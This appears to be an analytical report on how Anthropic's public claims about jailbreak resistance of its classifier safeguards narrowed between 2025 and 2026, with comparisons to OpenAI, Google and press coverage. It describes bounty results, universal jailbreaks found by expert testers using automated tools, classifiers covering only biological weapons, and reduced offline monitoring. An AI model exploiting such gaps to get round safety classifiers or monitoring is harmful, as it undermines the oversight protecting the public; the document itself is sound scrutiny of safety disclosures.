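Another limit was much harder to find. Anthropic explained in a footnote to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the long report behind the announcement, that the classifiers would at first cover only biological weapons. The policy's threshold concerned all four kinds of weapon, and Anthropic still concluded in the report that its measures made it robust to persistent misuse of the model's abilities across all four. For the other three, the model had no new classifiers and presumably relied mostly on refusal training,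 which Anthropic knew was easy to defeat.

By February 2026, Anthropic was describing its record in terms of "publicly known" universal jailbreaks, which excludes any that testers report privately or attackers keep secret. It had already used that qualifier in its May 2025 safeguards report. The bigger change was in its policy. Version 3, also published by February 2026, recommends that every developer of such models make a "strong case" that its protections are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic says it meets this recommendation.

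The words "sustainably" and "reliably" exclude an attacker who gets through for only an afternoon or whose method works on only half the questions. In 2025, Anthropic presented the idea that attackers need months of help as an assumption behind its reading of the policy, and admitted that other readings were possible. In 2026, it built the assumption into the recommended standard, where a reader is less likely to notice that it is an assumption. Anthropic also kept its older wording, still describing the goal of ASL-3 as robustness to persistent misuse.

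In its statement on Fable 5, Anthropic no longer suggested that the absence of a universal jailbreak would last. It said that before the launch the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding one. If that is accurate, it is a real achievement, since AISI had reported six months earlier that it found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. But in the same statement Anthropic predicted that someone would eventually find one for Fable 5 too.

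### Whether the limits stood next to the claims

Anthropic narrowed its claims fairly openly. It listed what ASL-3 does not aim to do in the same paragraph as the claim that ASL-3 limits universal jailbreaks. In the Fable 5 statement, it followed the sentence about universal jailbreaks with a warning that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks. It also said that it had given this warning at launch. A report from that time in VKTR, a trade publication, supports this, describing both the unsuccessful search for universal jailbreaks and Anthropic's acknowledgement that completely preventing them is probably impossible.

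The summaries are less careful. Anthropic writes in the executive summary of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical document released with the models, that Fable 5's safeguards "block its ability to perform tasks" in dangerous fields, including biology and cybersecurity. In a later post on the cyber safeguards, Anthropic explains that it doesn't intend to block all cybersecurity work, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Even for the tasks it does want to block, "block" describes the safeguards' purpose, which they don't always achieve.

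The 30 June post has a similar problem. After describing how well Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws, Anthropic writes that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" because of its safeguards. Both products run on the same underlying model, so Fable 5 still has these abilities, behind safeguards that Anthropic expects someone to break one day. Anthropic explains this several paragraphs later, but an ordinary reader could easily stop before then and conclude that Fable 5 can't do what Mythos 5 does.

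### Whether the threshold stayed fixed

The developer did not openly narrow its public claim. This matters because whether anyone succeeded in the 2024 bounty depends on how success is defined. A developer can require answers to all of the questions or to most of them, with either half the detail of an unguarded model's answers or about the same detail. The claim that nobody succeeded was true under three of these four definitions. It was false under the fourth, because nine reports got answers with half the detail to most of the questions.

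In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic accurately stated that no universal jailbreak gave "a similar level of detail to an unguarded model across most target queries". But its bounty counted half that detail as a success, so a reader who knew that rule could easily conclude, wrongly, that no universal jailbreak had provided even half the detail.

The January 2026 paper has the same inconsistency in the opposite direction. In the abstract, Cunningham and colleagues claim that no attack on their final system got answers to all eight questions "comparable in detail to an undefended model". In the body, they make the stronger claim that no attack got all eight answers with even half that detail. The abstract therefore understates the result, which suggests that the shifting thresholds come at least partly from carelessness rather than from a wish to make the system look better.

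Anthropic has also made one threshold stricter. In 2024 it refused to count the only report with answers to all ten questions, because the answers came from a programming error. In its May 2025 safeguards report, it wrote that it recognises "jailbreaks due to infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities", which is a better rule.

The baseline for measuring harm has moved in the other direction. In a footnote to the same safeguards report, Anthropic defined harm as what AI adds for attackers who otherwise had only the tools available in 2023, a baseline that stays fixed as AI improves. In 2026, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that its safeguards made its risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". This newer baseline rises whenever any company releases a more capable model, so the same jailbreak looks less harmful over time.

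The two statements concern different fields, biological weapons in 2025 and hacking in 2026, and a company might have good reasons to use different baselines for them. Anthropic also hasn't abandoned the broader question. In its February 2026 risk report, it estimated both the risk its models add beyond that from other companies' models and the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. It rated both very low for known chemical and biological weapons. Still, someone who had read only the 2025 footnote would misunderstand what Anthropic meant by "no uplift" in June 2026.

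### The footnote on expert testers

The January 2026 paper needs the closest reading because Cunningham and colleagues make similar claims about two of their four systems, the two-stage system and the production system that followed it.

In the main text on the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues write that "no single jailbreak for this system was able to answer all target queries" in detail similar to an unguarded model's. They add in a footnote to that sentence that expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools.

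Both statements may be true, since the paragraph reports the bounty's results and bounty testers found no such jailbreak. The experts' jailbreaks may also have produced less detail than an unguarded model would, because elsewhere in the paper half that detail is enough to count. But the sentence isn't limited to the bounty, so a reader who skipped the footnote would believe that the two-stage system had no known universal jailbreak, when Anthropic knew of more than one.

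According to the abstract, no attack on the production system succeeded on all eight questions in over 1,700 hours of testing. The experts' jailbreaks in the footnote don't contradict this, because they worked on the earlier system.

The footnote affects how much weight the abstract's claim deserves. Cunningham and colleagues tested the production system with the same bounty method they had used on the two-stage system, but with about a third as many queries. They thank AISI, the US testing centre CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking "various versions" of the system, but don't say which, or whether the experts who broke the two-stage system also tried the production one. If those experts tried and failed, that would be the best evidence in the paper, and it would be odd to leave it out. If they didn't try, the claim rests on a method that had already missed universal jailbreaks in the two-stage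 system.

The paper's main comparison of the four systems also leaves out the experts' jailbreaks. It ranks the systems by how many high-risk vulnerabilities the testers found per thousand queries, and by that measure the two-stage system and the combined classifier before it look equally strong. Cunningham and colleagues report neither the number of expert jailbreaks nor the hours they took, so readers can't tell whether including them would have changed the ranking.

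In its short post about the paper, which reached a wider audience, Anthropic reports that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak" but omits the paper's definition of one, which specifies eight questions and a level of detail. The company mentions the 1,700 hours and the single high-risk vulnerability, and warns that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, but it does not mention the experts.

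The post also understates the failures of the older design. Anthropic writes that the first generation of classifiers "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks and that a bounty turned up one, apparently the jailbreak from the public demo of February 2025. The paper reports that testers found four more in a later implementation of the same design. The full record is at least five universal jailbreaks against the old design, one against the combined classifier, and an unstated number against the two-stage system, but someone who read only the post would think the count had gone from one to none.

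### The record Anthropic has published since May 2025

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is the fullest account of how the safeguards have performed in use. The company reported there that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since the launch, and it disclosed several failures and changes that outsiders could not have discovered.

In May 2025 Anthropic expected that it could often adjust its classifiers to stop a new jailbreak within one to ten days, and said it had effective fixes for every jailbreak found so far. Nine months later, it reported that the jailbreaks testers had disclosed privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", and that it was still working on the most recent one. It didn't say how many jailbreaks there were, how many were universal, or how long each repair took. Outsiders therefore can't update Anthropic's estimate of how often a public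 universal jailbreak would be available, which depends directly on repair time. Anthropic promised to return to the subject in its next report.

In May 2025, Anthropic called offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers review past traffic, "an important backstop" and listed it as part of how it met three of the policy's seven criteria. Monitoring was also meant to reveal which jailbreaks attackers were using in practice. By February 2026, the company had given it less priority because the results weren't useful enough. Anthropic reported this in a list of all changes since the previous report, but didn't discuss how it affected the evidence for its statement that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak. Without strong monitoring of its own traffic, that statement rested mainly on what bounty testers reported and what its contractors found online. Four months later,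 Anthropic was again presenting monitoring as a main defence for Fable 5.

The redactions are harder to assess. Anthropic removed an appendix, a section on one of its safeguards, and one of the five items in its list of changes. It marked each removal and cited public safety, a plausible reason since attackers can read the document. But an outsider can't tell whether the hidden change made the safeguards stronger or weaker. Anthropic also withheld some of the material behind its claim that most jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Other researchers at the company challenged that claim three months later. An independent reviewer with access to the full text could have checked both points without revealing anything to attackers.

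The published record was also incomplete in a way Anthropic apparently didn't know about. Throughout the period the February report covers, Anthropic's contractors were using models with the blocking classifiers switched off, and the consistency checks described in the report didn't include the contractors' platforms.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has been blunter than Anthropic about universal jailbreaks. In its safety report for GPT-5.6, it accepted that some probably exist for any model and disclosed in the main text, not a footnote, that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. OpenAI also narrowed its claims less than Anthropic did over this period, because it had been claiming that attacks require substantial resources, not that testers had found no universal jailbreaks.

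OpenAI has been less consistent in which figures it publishes. For GPT-5.5, it reported how many hours an expert needed to break the safeguards, but for GPT-6 Astra, *Path to Astra* gives a refusal rate, so the public can't compare the two generations on the same measure. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have published what testers found in its biology bounties.

Some claims about safeguards are easier to keep accurate because a new jailbreak doesn't make them untrue. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, explains how a filter works: the first layer of its biology safeguards is a fast classifier that decides whether content concerns biology at all. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety similarly treats red teaming as a way to measure difficulty, not as proof of safety. But neither wording tells the public much about whether a particular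 model is safe. Anthropic reports that named groups searched for universal jailbreaks and found none, which exposes it to being proved wrong in a way the other two companies mostly avoid.

### How the press passed the claims on

Ordinary readers mostly learn about safeguards from news reports, which have less room for qualifications. For example, when Fable 5 launched, ITPro quoted Anthropic as saying that an external bug bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing" and that outside red-teaming organisations had not found any either.

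Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported the result accurately and quoted Anthropic's statement that the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". The word "robust" comes from the 2025 policy. Here it means only that Anthropic judged the safeguards good enough for release, but a reader could easily take it to mean that attacks fail.

eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* went further and told readers that Anthropic had tested the model "to prove the robustness of these barriers". No search of this kind can prove that. If 1,000 hours pass without a find, the true rate could still be as high as one universal jailbreak every 330 hours or so, by the same calculation as for the earlier bounties. eWeek also attributed the 1,000 hours to outside red teamers and mentioned the bounty separately,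 though Anthropic had given that figure for the bounty. The slip makes the testing sound more extensive than the launch wording did.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) left out the testing in its summary of the launch and wrote that the safeguards "prevent everyday coders from using the model to hack infrastructure". Anthropic could not defend such an unqualified claim about attackers in general, but the safeguards probably would stop someone without unusual skill or persistence. Quartz, reporting the government's order a few days later, attributed the claim to Anthropic and listed the testers, but omitted the word "yet" from Anthropic's statement that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

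None of these reports is badly wrong, and Anthropic can't control what journalists leave out, but the omissions mostly favour it. "Universal" sounds like a word for the most serious kind of attack, so a reader told that nobody found a universal jailbreak will tend to assume that lesser jailbreaks are rare or harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that narrow jailbreaks exist for every model, but a general reader has to know what "universal" excludes to understand the headline claim. "Testers found ways round some of the safeguards, but no single method that worked on everything" would be slightly longer and much harder to misread.

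### The case that the narrowing is candid

Nearly all the evidence that Anthropic's claims have narrowed comes from Anthropic. It disclosed the slow repairs, the reduced monitoring and the experts' jailbreaks, and few outsiders could have learned of any of these otherwise. A company that wanted to hide that it had narrowed its claims could have kept using the word "robust" and published much less.

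Anthropic also explained its reasoning when it first had to apply the policy. At the start of the safeguards report, it acknowledged that people could reasonably interpret the robustness standard in several ways, described stricter readings, and argued against them. It then listed reasons to doubt its own evidence. The classifiers in its products were smaller than the ones testers had attacked and were tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests, so the products might be easier to break than the versions tested. Anthropic also reported that its new classifiers had blocked only 64.6% of the questions in one public test of hazardous knowledge and 72.3% in a virology test, and explained that both tests leave out the most dangerous material.

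The narrower claims are also better because they are easier to disprove. A single working method is enough to show that a system has a universal jailbreak, but nobody could say what would show that it isn't "robust to persistent attempts". Anthropic predicted that someone would find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which made it harder to treat the eventual discovery as a scandal. In doing so, it also gave the government, its customers and its competitors a reason to doubt the product on the day it went on sale, probably deliberately.

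### The case that the narrowing is quiet

Anthropic explained what "robust" meant in the same month it needed to meet the standard. By then it had a model ready to release and test results showing what its classifiers could and couldn't do. A company that interprets its promise after seeing the results can choose a reading it has already satisfied. Anthropic's safeguards would have failed the stricter readings it rejected. It was honest to acknowledge those readings, but nobody independent chose between them.

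Developers also tend to state the limits where few people look. Anthropic put four important ones in footnotes: that the policy had no pass mark, that the ASL-3 classifiers covered only biological weapons, that the company measured harm against the tools of 2023, and that experts had found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system. The reassuring half of each appears in a main text, an abstract or a post. If the placement were accidental, some of the reassuring claims should be in footnotes too.

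Each step was small and had a reason, so Anthropic didn't have to announce a retreat in any single document, but the combined effect is large. Anthropic's most prominent claims can now all still be true even if an attacker has a jailbreak that works on half the questions, one that nobody has published, one for a type of weapon that the classifiers don't cover, or one that requires an expert with automated tools. The February 2026 report lists changes to the safeguards but not to the claims, so a reader has to compare the documents to see how much the wording has changed.

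There is a strong case that Anthropic published the facts, but a much weaker case that it put them where they would change anyone's mind. Someone who reads every footnote will get a fairly accurate picture of the safeguards, including most of their failures. Government officials, customers and journalists are more likely to read only the abstract or the post. If Anthropic had added one sentence to the January 2026 post disclosing that experts had broken the previous version, it would have removed the most serious complaint about its openness.
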